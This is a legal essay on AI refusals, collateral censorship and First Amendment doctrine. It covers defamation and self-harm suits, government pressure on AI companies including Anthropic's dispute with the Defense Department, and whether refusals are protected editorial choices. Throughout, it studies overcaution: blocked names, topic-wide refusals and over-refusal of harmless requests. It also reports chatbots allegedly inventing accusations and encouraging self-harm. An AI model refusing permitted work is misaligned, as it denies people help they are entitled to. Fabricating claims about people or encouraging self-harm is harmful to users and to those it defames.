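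Which argument is better depends on the request. If a reporter asks a model to tighten an exposé she has drafted, she is the original speaker, and a refusal for fear of a lawsuit is collateral censorship in the ordinary sense. If someone asks the model who the radio host is, a refusal silences no author. The company is the nearest thing to a speaker, but it will give up its own speech almost as easily as a company that hosts other people's speech would give up theirs, and readers will lose the answer. *Smith* treats that loss to readers as a reason to limit liability.

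Wu's theory suggests a different remedy for the second case. He thinks if Rosenthal would censor herself too much, courts should change defamation law for speakers in general rather than pretend she is an intermediary. The same reasoning would give an AI company a more forgiving standard of fault instead of immunity. He also accepts that the law can treat a newspaper and its writers as a single speaker, even though the newspaper will then suppress some of what they write.

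### Duties that only a company can have

Wu also argues that immunity should not cover duties that make sense only for an intermediary. His main example is a suit against MySpace, an early social network. A 13-year-old girl told the site she was 18, which gave her a public profile. A 19-year-old man found the profile, contacted her and later sexually assaulted her. She and her parents argued that MySpace should have verified its users' ages, but a federal appeals court held that Section 230 barred the claim.

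Wu thinks the court was wrong. Nobody could sensibly require the girl to verify her own statement, so the duty was never meant for speakers, and we can't say it makes an intermediary more cautious than a speaker would be. Age checks might still keep some adults offline, and might even violate the First Amendment, but those are objections to the duty itself.

Many claims against AI companies concern safeguards that only the company can provide, such as checking a user's age, limiting the length of a session or showing a crisis line to someone who mentions suicide. The judge in *Garcia* allowed claims about Character.AI's design but not about the ideas its chatbots expressed.

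The distinction is harder to maintain for a chatbot than for MySpace, which could have checked ages without changing what users wrote. What a chatbot says is a large part of its design. The easiest way to make one safer for suicidal users may be to train it to avoid the subject, but it would then also turn away a novelist, or a father who wants to know how to talk to his daughter. So a duty that applies only to the company can still produce the overblocking that Wu describes.

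### The defamation suits

Mark Walters, a radio host who supports gun rights, sued OpenAI in Georgia in 2023. The journalist Frederick Riehl had asked ChatGPT to summarize a real court complaint, and the summary described the complaint as accusing Walters of embezzling from a gun-rights group. The complaint had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl soon realized the accusation was false and did not publish it.

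Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, without a trial. She held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact, because ChatGPT had warned him that it could be wrong and he had good reason to doubt it. She also found no evidence that OpenAI had been negligent, had known about the falsehood, or had recklessly ignored it. Walters had suffered no financial loss. Her decision did not rest on Section 230.

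*Walters* should encourage companies to warn users about mistakes rather than refuse to discuss real people. But it may not help companies much in other cases, because Riehl had the real complaint to check against and quickly stopped believing the answer. If an employer asked about a job applicant and believed a similar falsehood, the applicant would have a much stronger claim.

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Meta in April 2025, alleging that its AI had falsely connected him to the attack on the US Capitol. Meta settled in August and made him an adviser on political bias in its AI. In October he sued Google in Delaware for at least $15 million, alleging that its models had invented accusations of sexual assault against him and cited nonexistent news stories. Google responded that such errors are a known problem that it discloses and tries to reduce, and that a creative user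 can get a chatbot to produce misleading output.

Starbuck says he warned Google before he sued. If so, his case differs from *Walters*, because a company that has been warned can no longer say it didn't know. This matters for collateral censorship because the company's easiest response to a warning is to stop its model from discussing the person at all, even to report true things the person would like to hide.

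### Suits over self-harm and violence

The suits over deaths and injuries could have a larger effect because they concern subjects that many people ask about. Law360's *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide* describes "mounting litigation", including a Canadian mother's claim over her daughter's death. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* reports on a man with bipolar disorder who alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. He blames a lack of safeguards. On October 16, 2026, the advocacy group Tech Justice Law announced three more suits against OpenAI in San Francisco over the death of a 15-year-old and harm to users' mental health.

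Another plaintiff, a Florida pastor, says ChatGPT gave him dangerous medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. He alleges that the advice led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, according to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. A company worried about such claims could train its models to refer everyone who asks about chest pain to a doctor. That would protect people in the pastor's position, but it would make the models less useful to someone who has already seen a doctor and wants to understand the diagnosis.

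In the suit over the Florida State University shooting, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman was planning and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

OpenAI's first argument resembles Smith's defense that he had not read the book. OpenAI's argument would be less convincing if its software had flagged the gunman's conversations. *Smith* allows a court to infer knowledge from the circumstances, and a plaintiff could argue that a flag is enough. But a rule that treated every flag as knowledge would give companies a reason to monitor less, as the Prodigy decision did.

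### Whether lawsuits have changed what models refuse

The best evidence comes from late 2024, when users noticed that ChatGPT stopped with an error whenever it was about to write certain people's names. One was Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue OpenAI in 2023 because ChatGPT falsely said he had gone to prison for bribery. Another was Jonathan Turley, a law professor whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of sexual harassment. The block would also have kept ChatGPT from naming these people in true stories, or naming anyone else who shared their names. OpenAI said it had blocked one name, David Mayer, by mistake, but did not explain the others. Fear of lawsuits is the obvious explanation for blocking Hood's name, although privacy complaints could account for some of the names.

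OpenAI and Character.AI both moved to restrict teenagers' conversations with their chatbots after being sued over teenagers' deaths. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, who was 16, sued OpenAI over his suicide. Three weeks later, Sam Altman announced that the company would train ChatGPT not to discuss suicide or self-harm with teenagers, even for creative writing. In November, Character.AI, which was still fighting Garcia's suit, stopped allowing users under 18 to have open-ended chats with its characters.

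It is hard to say how much of this the lawsuits caused. The Federal Trade Commission had opened an inquiry into companion chatbots a few days before Altman's announcement, and parents were about to testify in the Senate. The companies also knew that children had died, and may have wanted to prevent more deaths whatever the law required.

This evidence is much weaker than Kreimer's evidence about internet providers, which had received specific demands and blocked specific sites. A better test would be to ask many models the same questions before and after a major ruling. If fear of liability were the cause, refusals should increase mainly on the subject of the ruling, and mainly in models from companies that American plaintiffs can easily sue. A model whose weights people had already downloaded to their own computers should not change at all.

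### When liability is deserved

Liability can lead to collateral censorship, but its benefits may outweigh that harm. In *Power Without Responsibility*, the law professor Rebecca Tushnet argues that intermediaries have power over individual speakers without matching responsibility for how they use it. She thinks the First Amendment leaves Congress fairly free to decide when intermediaries should be liable. Wu agrees that immunity harms some people, but he does not claim to know how to weigh a person's ruined reputation against the criticism of companies that liability would suppress. He also notes that courts tolerate some collateral censorship in obscenity cases. A seller who knows the general nature of explicit material bears the risk that it is illegal, even though this rule leads cautious sellers to drop some lawful material.

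At the other extreme, Mulligan's *Technological Intermediaries and Freedom of the Press* (2013) treats collateral censorship as a kind of prior restraint and argues for near-complete immunity for intermediaries. On this view, freedom of the press protects the technology that spreads speech as well as the people who write. If the government could punish the owner of a printing press for what customers print, it could silence authors it has no power to punish.

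That argument is weaker for AI. When a newspaper's website carries a reader's defamatory comment, the victim can at least try to sue the reader. When a model generates a false accusation in answer to an innocent question, the user has done nothing wrong and the model has no money to pay damages. Immunity for the developer would leave the victim with nobody to sue. So the reasons for protecting message boards do not apply to generated falsehoods, even though an AI company may be nearly as quick to censor as a message board.

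Strict liability would be a mistake too. Every model makes some false statements about people, and a company that had to pay for each one might refuse to let its model discuss any living person. A standard based on fault, like the one in *Walters*, exposes a careful company to less risk. A company could be negligent under that standard if its model kept repeating a falsehood after a credible complaint. But companies might give in to bad complaints as well. Wu cites a study of copyright notices in which more than 30 percent of the notices raised substantial legal questions, and anyone who dislikes a true story can claim that it is false.

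Meyerson's proposal would guard against this by delaying liability until a tribunal has ruled. A court could rule that Hood never went to prison for bribery, and the developer would be liable only if its model kept saying he had. The delay would be hard on Hood, but the model could still discuss everything else about him. The proposal would not work for suicide, because no tribunal can review a conversation before someone acts on it. There, a specific duty, such as showing a crisis line, would put less pressure on companies to avoid the whole subject than a general threat of damages whenever a conversation ends in harm.

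## Government mandates and pressure on AI companies

Fear of lawsuits can lead a company to block a subject, but governments can also intervene more directly. A legislature can forbid certain outputs, a regulator can threaten a company that allows them, or an official can ask the company to block them. The user may see the same refusal in every case, but has a constitutional complaint only if the state is responsible for it. The state's responsibility is easy to show when a statute requires the refusal. It is harder to show when the government informally pressured a private company to suppress or change speech, which lawyers call *jawboning*.

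A state can be responsible for an AI model's refusal without having done anything wrong. For example, if a law requires developers to block child sexual abuse material, the state is responsible for the resulting refusals, but the Constitution allows them.

### Laws against deepfakes

In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who makes political videos under the name Mr Reagan, posted a parody of a Kamala Harris campaign ad. It used an AI imitation of her voice to call her "the ultimate diversity hire". California Governor Gavin Newsom wrote that such videos should be illegal, and in September he signed two laws about election *deepfakes*, meaning realistic fake images, audio or video.

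The first law, AB 2839, allowed lawsuits against people who maliciously distributed "materially deceptive" content about a candidate in the 120 days before an election. Parody was exempt only if it carried a label in letters as large as any other text on the screen. Kohls said a label that size would fill his whole screen. The second law, AB 2655, required large online platforms to remove or label such content.

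In *Kohls v. Bonta*, a suit against California's attorney general, Judge John Mendez blocked most of AB 2839 in October 2024 and struck the law down in August 2025. He applied strict scrutiny because the law singled out speech by its content, and he called it "a hammer instead of a scalpel". California had less restrictive options, since people could answer a deceptive video with a truthful one and victims could already sue for defamation. He ruled against AB 2655 because Section 230 overrode it.

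*Kohls* protected a person who had used AI to make a video, so it does not settle whose speech a model's output is. But it shows how a state law can cause a model to refuse requests without mentioning AI models. If a developer had trained its model to refuse jokes about candidates because of AB 2839, California would have been largely responsible for those refusals. A developer that challenged a law like AB 2655 might not be able to rely on Section 230, and would then need a First Amendment argument.

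In 2026 xAI, which makes the Grok models, challenged Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which turn an ordinary photo of a real person into a fake nude. Unlike California's laws, which dealt with what people distributed, a ban on a tool applies before the image exists. This helps victims, who can seldom get an image back once it has spread. But it could also stop lawful uses of the same tool, such as an artist's work with a consenting model.

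Minnesota has a stronger interest to defend than California had, because counter-speech can correct a false political ad but can't undo the harm of a fake nude. In *State v. Casillas* (2020), the Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the state's law against distributing private sexual images without consent, even under strict scrutiny. But that law punished people for sharing the images, so the case supports Minnesota's goal better than it supports a ban on tools. The scope of such a ban also matters. If the maker of a general image model is liable whenever a user gets around its safeguards, the maker's safest response is to stop the model from drawing real people at all, which would also block political cartoons of them.

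### Threats without an order

In the 1950s Rhode Island set up a commission to protect young people from indecent books. The commission could not ban books, but it sent notices to Max Silverstein, the main distributor of Bantam's paperbacks in the state, listing titles it considered unsuitable for people under 18. It thanked him in advance for his cooperation and reminded him that it could recommend prosecutions and gave its lists to the police. A police officer usually visited afterwards to ask what he had done in response. Silverstein stopped selling the books, including to adults.

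Four publishers sued, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island argued that the commission only gave advice, which Silverstein was free to ignore. Justice Brennan wrote that people do not lightly disregard officials' "thinly veiled threats" to prosecute them. The publishers could sue even though the commission had never written to them, because the notices were aimed at their books.

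The Court returned to the subject in *NRA v. Vullo* (2024). Maria Vullo ran New York's Department of Financial Services, which regulates insurers. According to the National Rifle Association (NRA), she met executives of the insurer Lloyd's after the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida, and told them about violations she had found in how Lloyd's sold insurance. She allegedly offered leniency if Lloyd's stopped doing business with gun groups, and Lloyd's agreed.

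All nine justices held that, if the allegations were true, Vullo had violated the First Amendment. Officials may criticize a group and try to persuade others to shun it, but they may not use their power to punish or suppress its views. To tell persuasion from coercion, the Court used four factors that lower courts had developed, none of which is decisive alone: the official's wording and tone, whether the official had power over the recipient, whether the recipient took the message as a threat, and whether the message mentioned bad consequences.

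Although the NRA won on the principle, an appeals court dismissed its damages claim in 2025 because the law had not been clear enough in 2018 for Vullo to know that she was breaking it.

### Why users struggle to prove pressure

Most users have no evidence of government pressure comparable to the notices Silverstein's publishers had or the NRA's account of the meeting. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), two states and five social media users claimed that the Biden administration had pressured platforms to remove posts about COVID-19 and elections. White House officials had sent angry emails to Facebook and publicly raised the possibility of new regulation. The Court ruled against them 6–3 without deciding whether this was coercion.

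Justice Amy Coney Barrett's majority opinion said that the plaintiffs had not shown *standing*, the personal stake a person needs in order to sue, despite a record of more than 26,000 pages. Each had to show that a particular platform had restricted their posts because of pressure from a particular official. But the platforms had their own reasons to remove such posts and had begun tightening their rules before much of the pressure started. Because the plaintiffs wanted an injunction, they also had to show that the pressure was likely to harm them again, but it had mostly died down by the time they sued.

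The plaintiffs also claimed a right to hear other people the platforms had silenced. Barrett called this theory "startlingly broad" and said a listener needs a concrete, specific connection to the speaker. She cited *Mandel*, in which the professors had invited the speaker. Someone whose own question a model refused can at least cite that question, but someone who merely regrets that models have become more cautious probably cannot sue.

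Some features of AI refusals make causation harder to prove than it was in *Murthy*. Someone whose post is deleted knows what it said, but a refused request produces no text. A model may also refuse a request one day and comply the next for reasons unrelated to any official. However, a user can send a model the same question a hundred times, and researchers can compare the results with earlier tests, which is not possible with the removal of a Facebook post.

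### Officials who take credit

The evidence was much stronger in a case about Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Kassandra Rosado ran a Facebook group of nearly 100,000 people who shared sightings of ICE agents around Chicago. Another plaintiff, Kreisau Group, made Eyes Up, a phone app for documenting the agents' actions. Techdirt's *Court To Bondi* (2026) reports that the platforms had reviewed both and found they complied with the rules. Out of thousands of posts in Rosado's group, Facebook had removed only five posts and comments, and had told her these did not count against the group.

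In October 2025 the activist Laura Loomer complained about the group in a post that tagged Attorney General Pam Bondi. Two days later Facebook disabled the group, and Bondi announced the same day that it had acted after "outreach" from the Justice Department. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem also took credit, told platforms to be "PROACTIVE" and promised to prosecute people who exposed agents' identities. Bondi told Fox News about the Justice Department's demands on Apple.

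In April 2026 Judge Jorge Alonso granted a preliminary injunction against both departments. He found that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in showing that the government had coerced Facebook and Apple into suppressing protected speech. The ruling is not final, but it illustrates what evidence can satisfy *Murthy*. The platform's earlier approval made it less likely that it had acted independently, the timing was close, and officials said publicly that they had caused the removal.

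Few officials will give plaintiffs such clear evidence again. An official who wants an AI company to restrict its model can ask by phone instead, and a company that needs government contracts or licenses has strong reasons not to disclose the call.

### Missouri's letter about a ranking

Officials also press companies over answers their models have given. In July 2025 Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta about a test in which someone asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents from best to worst on antisemitism. Three put Donald Trump last, and one refused to answer. Bailey suggested that the rankings could be deceptive under Missouri's consumer protection law. He demanded internal records about how the companies shaped their models' answers and said they might lose legal protection.

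Missouri had been the lead plaintiff in *Murthy*, where it accused federal officials of bullying technology companies. Bailey's letters share several features that mattered in *Vullo*. His office could sue the companies, the letters mentioned legal consequences, and they objected to a political opinion. A state may investigate real deception, such as a company that promises neutrality and secretly instructs its model to favor one party. But a ranking of presidents is an opinion, and it is hard to see how a court could decide which ranking is correct.

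Missouri's letters would make it responsible for a refusal only if a company changed its model because of them. The easiest change would be to have the model decline all such rankings, as Microsoft's Copilot already had. An official who complains about a biased answer may therefore cause a refusal. Federal officials have also addressed political slant, through rules on "woke" AI and a proposed Federal Trade Commission statement.

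### *Anthropic v. Department of War*

In most jawboning cases, the government wants a company to restrict more speech, but in 2026 it punished Anthropic for keeping restrictions that officials wanted removed.

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, had been using a special version of Claude since March 2025. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes contract terms that barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons and thought the law had not caught up with AI's surveillance capabilities. These restrictions were contractual promises rather than model refusals, and Anthropic could not see the department's prompts and had no technical means of enforcing the terms.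 The order also mentions some refusals by the model at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which had been using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

In the fall of 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its other restrictions but kept those two. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it did not, he would either label it a "supply chain risk" or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without the limits. The first threat implied that Claude was a danger to national security, and the second that it was essential.

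Dario Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. The formal designation followed on March 3. Anthropic estimated that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars.

### The finding of retaliation

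On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on its First Amendment claim without a trial. To prove retaliation, the company had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's response would discourage an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. If the company showed all three, the government could still defeat the claim by proving that it would have responded the same way without the speech.

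Lin found that Amodei's public and private statements about the limits of military AI were protected speech. The government hadn't disputed that its measures would discourage speech. She cited officials' own words as evidence of motive. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric", and the four-page memo justifying the designation included a complaint that the company had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

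The government argued that the case involved only a disagreement over contract terms, not speech. Lin responded by citing *Vullo*, in which the Supreme Court rejected the idea that officials can avoid the First Amendment by targeting a group's business relationships. The government also asked for the extra leeway courts give it as an employer or customer. Lin thought this leeway covers ending a contract but not ordering other companies to stay away from Anthropic, and she found that the government would lose even with it.

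The government's best argument was that Anthropic's rejection of the contract term, rather than its speech, caused the measures. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and the measures came only after the rejection. The government said the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had rejected the term silently. The timing gives this some support, because Hegseth made his threat before Amodei's public refusal and tied it to the contract.

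Lin replied that the same restrictions had been in place for two years, during which the department had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance. Nobody raised a supply chain risk until the negotiations had become public. On March 4, the day after the formal designation, a senior official emailed Amodei that "we are very close here" on a deal, which seems inconsistent with suspecting the company of sabotage. Her reasoning is most persuasive about the ban on all business with military contractors. A customer that dislikes a contract term can buy from someone else, but that does not explain why a company that makes boots for the Army should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

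Thayer (2026), *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, criticizes the decision. Joel Thayer, of the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief for the government in a related case. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and refuse its business, but he objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty that arises when a supplier of critical software keeps control over lawful military uses. That uncertainty is a good reason to choose another supplier, and Lin agreed that the department was free to do so.

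The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, had filed briefs supporting Anthropic. Its *Judge Rules DoD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* (2026) welcomes the ruling but notes that it left open whether a company's choices about how people may use its technology are themselves protected speech. Judge Lin based her decision on what Anthropic had said about its limits, and she did not reach its separate claims of content and viewpoint discrimination. A company that kept the same limits without explaining them to anyone would therefore have a weaker case.

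The gap matters when a model refuses a request. If an agency threatened a developer because its model would not write propaganda, and the developer had never publicly discussed the subject, the developer would have to argue that training the model to refuse was itself a protected choice. That argument raises again the unsettled question of whose speech a model's output is.

### The separate case in Washington

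Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws. Congress assigned challenges under the second to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which upheld the designation under that law 2–1 on September 25. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority took seriously the danger that an overly constrained model might shut down during a military operation.

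The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. Judge Gregory Katsas accepted that Anthropic's advocacy was protected but found that the department had excluded the company for its "refusal to assent to a contract term" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Lin had rejected this argument about cause a month earlier.

The two rulings conflict less than they seem. Lin also reviewed Trump's order and Hegseth's ban on dealings with contractors, which contained the most openly hostile language and went furthest beyond military purchasing. The first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the second doesn't use that word. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the first. But the two courts disagree about why the department called Anthropic a risk, a question they both considered.

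The D.C. Circuit's reading of the second law could affect ordinary output restrictions. That law covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging or controlling something and "deny" to mean declining to grant it. Neither requires a bad motive. Under those definitions, a developer that openly trains a model to refuse certain military requests could be a supply chain risk. The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the law was meant for deceptive acts of subversion. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the department's terms or risk the same label. CCIA, a trade group, had supported Anthropic in the case,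 but its account of the definitions agrees with Bot Mutiny's.

Neither dispute is necessarily over. The government appealed Lin's March preliminary injunction, and both sides agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. After her August decision, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reported that the government was expected to appeal again. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings in favor of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

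### A test for attributing a refusal to the state

In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), a case about nursing homes, the Supreme Court held that a state is responsible for a private decision if it coerced the decision or encouraged it so strongly that the choice was really the state's. Merely approving of the decision or going along with it is not enough. *Blum* and the speech cases suggest three questions to ask about an AI system's refusal.

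| Question | Evidence for state responsibility | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Did a law or an official seek this restriction? | A statute, letter or meeting record that identifies the subject | General talk about safety or responsibility |
| Would a sensible company have expected to suffer for saying no? | Power over the company, a mention of penalties, punishment of a competitor | An official with no such power, or companies that said no without consequences |
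| Would the model have answered otherwise? | A change soon after the demand, internal emails, earlier approval of the same content | A company rule that predates the demand, or the same change at companies nobody contacted |

The state is responsible if the answer to all three questions is yes. When a statute requires the restriction and sets a penalty, the first two can usually be answered from its text, and only the third needs investigation. An official who threatens a company without changing its behavior may still have violated the company's rights, as *Vullo* implies, but has not caused any refusal that a user could complain about.

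The third question defeated the plaintiffs in *Murthy*, and regular testing of models could help to answer it. Suppose an attorney general writes to one developer to complain about jokes about the governor. Before the letter, the developer's model refuses 5 percent of a fixed set of requests for such jokes, and afterwards it refuses 45 percent. Over the same period, the refusal rate of a competitor that received no letter rises from 5 to 15 percent. The estimated effect of the letter is then

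(45 − 5) − (15 − 5) = 30 percentage points.

The comparison matters because refusal rates also change for unrelated reasons. The estimate could be too low if the competitor also became more cautious after reading about the letter, or too high if the first developer happened to release a more cautious model that week. Testing jokes about other governors would help distinguish these cases, since a generally more cautious model should refuse those too. The comparison also requires test results from before the letter arrived, which is a good reason to run the tests continuously.

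Tests of this kind can show that a refusal followed a demand, but not what the official said or why the company gave in. To establish that, a court would need the correspondence, the dates when the company changed its rules or retrained the model, and testimony from the people who decided. Users rarely have any of this when they sue. SpeechMap's proposal that the government publish its demands, perhaps with a delay for real secrets, would help them more than a broader definition of coercion would.

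The hypothetical banking regulator's request for a filter on talk of bank failures meets the first part of the test, and it meets the third if the developer added the filter because of the request. The second part is doubtful because a banking regulator normally has no power over an AI company. If the developer were about to apply for a banking license, the case for the second part would be much stronger, even if the request were just as polite.

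The filter that Anthropic restored with Fable 5 in July has the opposite problem. The suspension makes the second question easy to answer, but there is no proof that an official sought a particular limit and that Anthropic would not have chosen it anyway. The new cybersecurity classifier is the strongest candidate for such a limit, because the government helped to develop it. The biology filter is older than the suspension, so when it blocks a user's toxicology question, the public evidence suggests that the refusal is Anthropic's own choice.

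## Refusals a company chooses for itself

Many of the refusals that annoy people involve no government official and no serious danger. A best man wants a crude wedding toast, a novelist wants a sex scene between two adults, and a student wants an essay arguing that the state should legalize all drugs. The model declines because its developer doesn't want to be associated with the result. None of these users has a constitutional claim against the developer. The First Amendment matters here mainly because the developer could use it as a defense if a legislature tried to make the model answer.

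### The right to leave things out

Texas tried something similar with social media in 2021, when it passed a law forbidding large platforms to "censor" users because of their viewpoint. The ban covered demoting or labeling a post as well as deleting it. Florida passed a related law the same year. Trade associations sued, and two federal appeals courts reached opposite results. The court that sided with Texas thought content moderation was "not speech."

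The platforms got most of what they wanted from the US Supreme Court's *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024). Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion relied on cases in which states had tried to make a newspaper print a politician's reply, a utility send out a consumer group's views with its newsletter, and a parade admit marchers its organizers had turned away. Kagan concluded that anyone who compiles other people's speech into their own expressive product may exclude messages they dislike, even if they include nearly everything else. A state may not override this freedom, called *editorial discretion*, to get a better balance of opinion.

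An AI developer would argue that if Facebook may delete a crude toast someone else wrote, a developer may surely decline to write one. That seems right, since people are more likely to blame a developer for its model's jokes than to blame Facebook for a stranger's. But Kagan was describing a feed, which combines many people's posts into one offering. A model answers one person at a time, and no reader sees the answers side by side. A court would have to decide whether millions of private conversations together count as an expressive product.

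*Moody* is also a weaker precedent than it appears. The Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had considered only the main feeds, not other services the laws might cover, such as direct messages. Justice Samuel Alito dismissed the majority's discussion of feeds as nonbinding. Only five justices joined the whole majority opinion, and one of them, Amy Coney Barrett, wrote separately to raise doubts about AI.

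### Decisions left to a model

In a passage quoted by The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog, Barrett imagined a platform whose owners "hand the reins to an AI tool" and tell it to remove "hateful" content. She asked, but did not answer, whether any human being with First Amendment rights has chosen to reject a particular point of view if a language model decides what counts as hateful.

Some of a model's trained refusals may not reflect a choice by its developer. A developer that writes a rule against sexual content has chosen to refuse a novelist's sex scene, but it has probably made no choice about a best man's toast. The model may refuse the toast because it learned from thousands of graded examples to avoid crude language and applied the pattern to a wedding speech. An editor can also delegate decisions to a deputy, but a deputy is a person with speech rights, unlike the model.

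The developer's defense that a refusal expresses its editorial judgment is weakest for an *over-refusal*, the refusal of a harmless and lawful request. Companies generally treat over-refusals as mistakes and try to reduce them, and a company that has told customers that a refusal is a bug will have trouble defending it in court as an editorial choice.

In the podcast episode *Barrett's Moody Concurrence*, Barthold calls the concurrence "oddly popular, wholly wrong" and argues that the First Amendment protects algorithms and AI. In *AI + 1A*, he argued that a human choice somewhere in the process is enough for protection. That would cover the toast, because somebody at the company chose to train the model to be polite.

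### The San Jose ruling

Barrett also asked about algorithms that simply show each user whatever that user will probably like. A court has since had to take a position on them because of a California law, SB 976, which bars platforms from giving minors feeds based on data about the user unless a parent consents, and sets a default limit of one hour a day. Meta, TikTok and Google argued that these feeds were their own expression. In August 2026, Judge Edward Davila of the US District Court for the Northern District of California refused to block the law (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026).

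Davila divided the making of a feed into two stages. The platform first excludes posts that break its written rules, such as those against hate speech. Software then predicts how likely the user is to like, comment on or finish each remaining item, and uses the combined predictions to rank the items. He considered the first stage expressive because the rules carry "a moral valence". A company that bans hate speech is saying that hate speech is bad. He considered the second stage "merely a mirror" of the user's own interests, which can fill a feed with cat videos even if the company's leaders have no view about cats.

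The companies pointed out that their employees had decided to aim for engagement. Davila replied that the employees had decided to show users whatever would interest them, but had left the algorithm to determine what that was.

Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), complains that courts are basing a rule on a question that Barrett never tried to answer. Other critics focus on minors. Calvert (2026), in *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights*, says the ruling hurts minors' ability to view lawful content efficiently, and Mackey (2026), in *California’s “Addictive Feeds” Law Violates Teens’ First Amendment Rights*, reports that EFF has argued the same case on teenagers' behalf. Davila answered that minors can still search for what they want. This is only partly convincing, because minors can't search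 for things they have never heard of.

The ruling is preliminary, and Davila noted that more evidence could change the result. Later in August, he declined to suspend the law while the companies appeal, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

Applied to AI companies, this reasoning might give a state more freedom to forbid a model's answers than to require them, which is the reverse of what most people who worry about AI censorship would want. Refusing the novelist's sex scene under a written policy resembles the stage that Davila thought was expressive, while writing whatever a user seems to want resembles the mirror.

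The analogy is limited because a model's answer consists of new sentences, whereas a feed rearranges what other people wrote. Whether those new sentences are anybody's speech is a separate dispute. The two stages are also harder to separate in a model. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* had already asked what happens when one algorithm both follows users' preferences and enforces community rules. Davila could separate the two because the platforms run them in sequence. A classifier that screens requests before they reach the model is also a separate stage, but a trained refusal is produced by the same process as every other answer.

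The ruling could also cost AI companies money. Lawyers have often assumed that a platform that adds its own content loses some protection under Section 230 but gains some under the First Amendment. *The Pipe, Not the Posts*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that Davila's order casts doubt on this assumption. AI companies already have a weak claim to Section 230 protection for what their models write, so they could end up with neither protection.

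### Declining to write and removing what someone wrote

Users may still feel censored even if a company has every right to refuse. The refusal is similar in motive to deleting a post, because the developer objects to what the toast would say, just as a platform objects to what a post says. The comparison is weaker on most other points.

When Facebook deletes a post, the author loses access to the people who would have read it there. A best man whose toast a model refuses to write loses no audience, because the model never controlled who came to the wedding. He can write the toast himself and give it to the same guests. But he starts with only an idea, while the author of the deleted post has usually kept the text or can reconstruct it, and can publish it elsewhere. For someone who wants to reach the public, losing the audience is normally a greater harm than being refused a draft.

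The two cases are much closer when the user brings a draft. If the novelist pastes in a finished chapter and asks the model to correct the punctuation, and the model declines because the chapter contains sex, the company's product has rejected existing text because of its content. She can still publish the chapter uncorrected or ask a friend to correct it.

How well the user can write without help also matters. A refusal might delay a professional comedian by ten minutes, but a person with severe dyslexia, or an immigrant who wants to complain to a newspaper in a language they barely know, might give up. They are still free to write without the AI, but telling them so doesn't help them much.

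### Refusal as a tax on a topic

SpeechMap accepts that people can still write without AI, but says this "gets less true every year". As more writing passes through AI systems, a model that avoids a subject makes it harder to write about than others, which SpeechMap calls a tax. It adds that English licensing never stopped anyone from talking in the town square. Licensing was still censorship because it controlled the printing press, the means of speaking to many people at once.

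A simple calculation shows what the size of the tax depends on. It is the extra effort a refusal causes:

tax = (effort by the best remaining method) − (effort with the usual model)

Suppose the best man could write the toast in 10 minutes with his usual model, 15 minutes with another model, including the time to find it, or two hours alone. If his usual model refuses but another will help, he loses 5 minutes. If no model will help, he loses 110. He might well accept a 5-minute delay, but a 110-minute delay could lead him to leave out the jokes.

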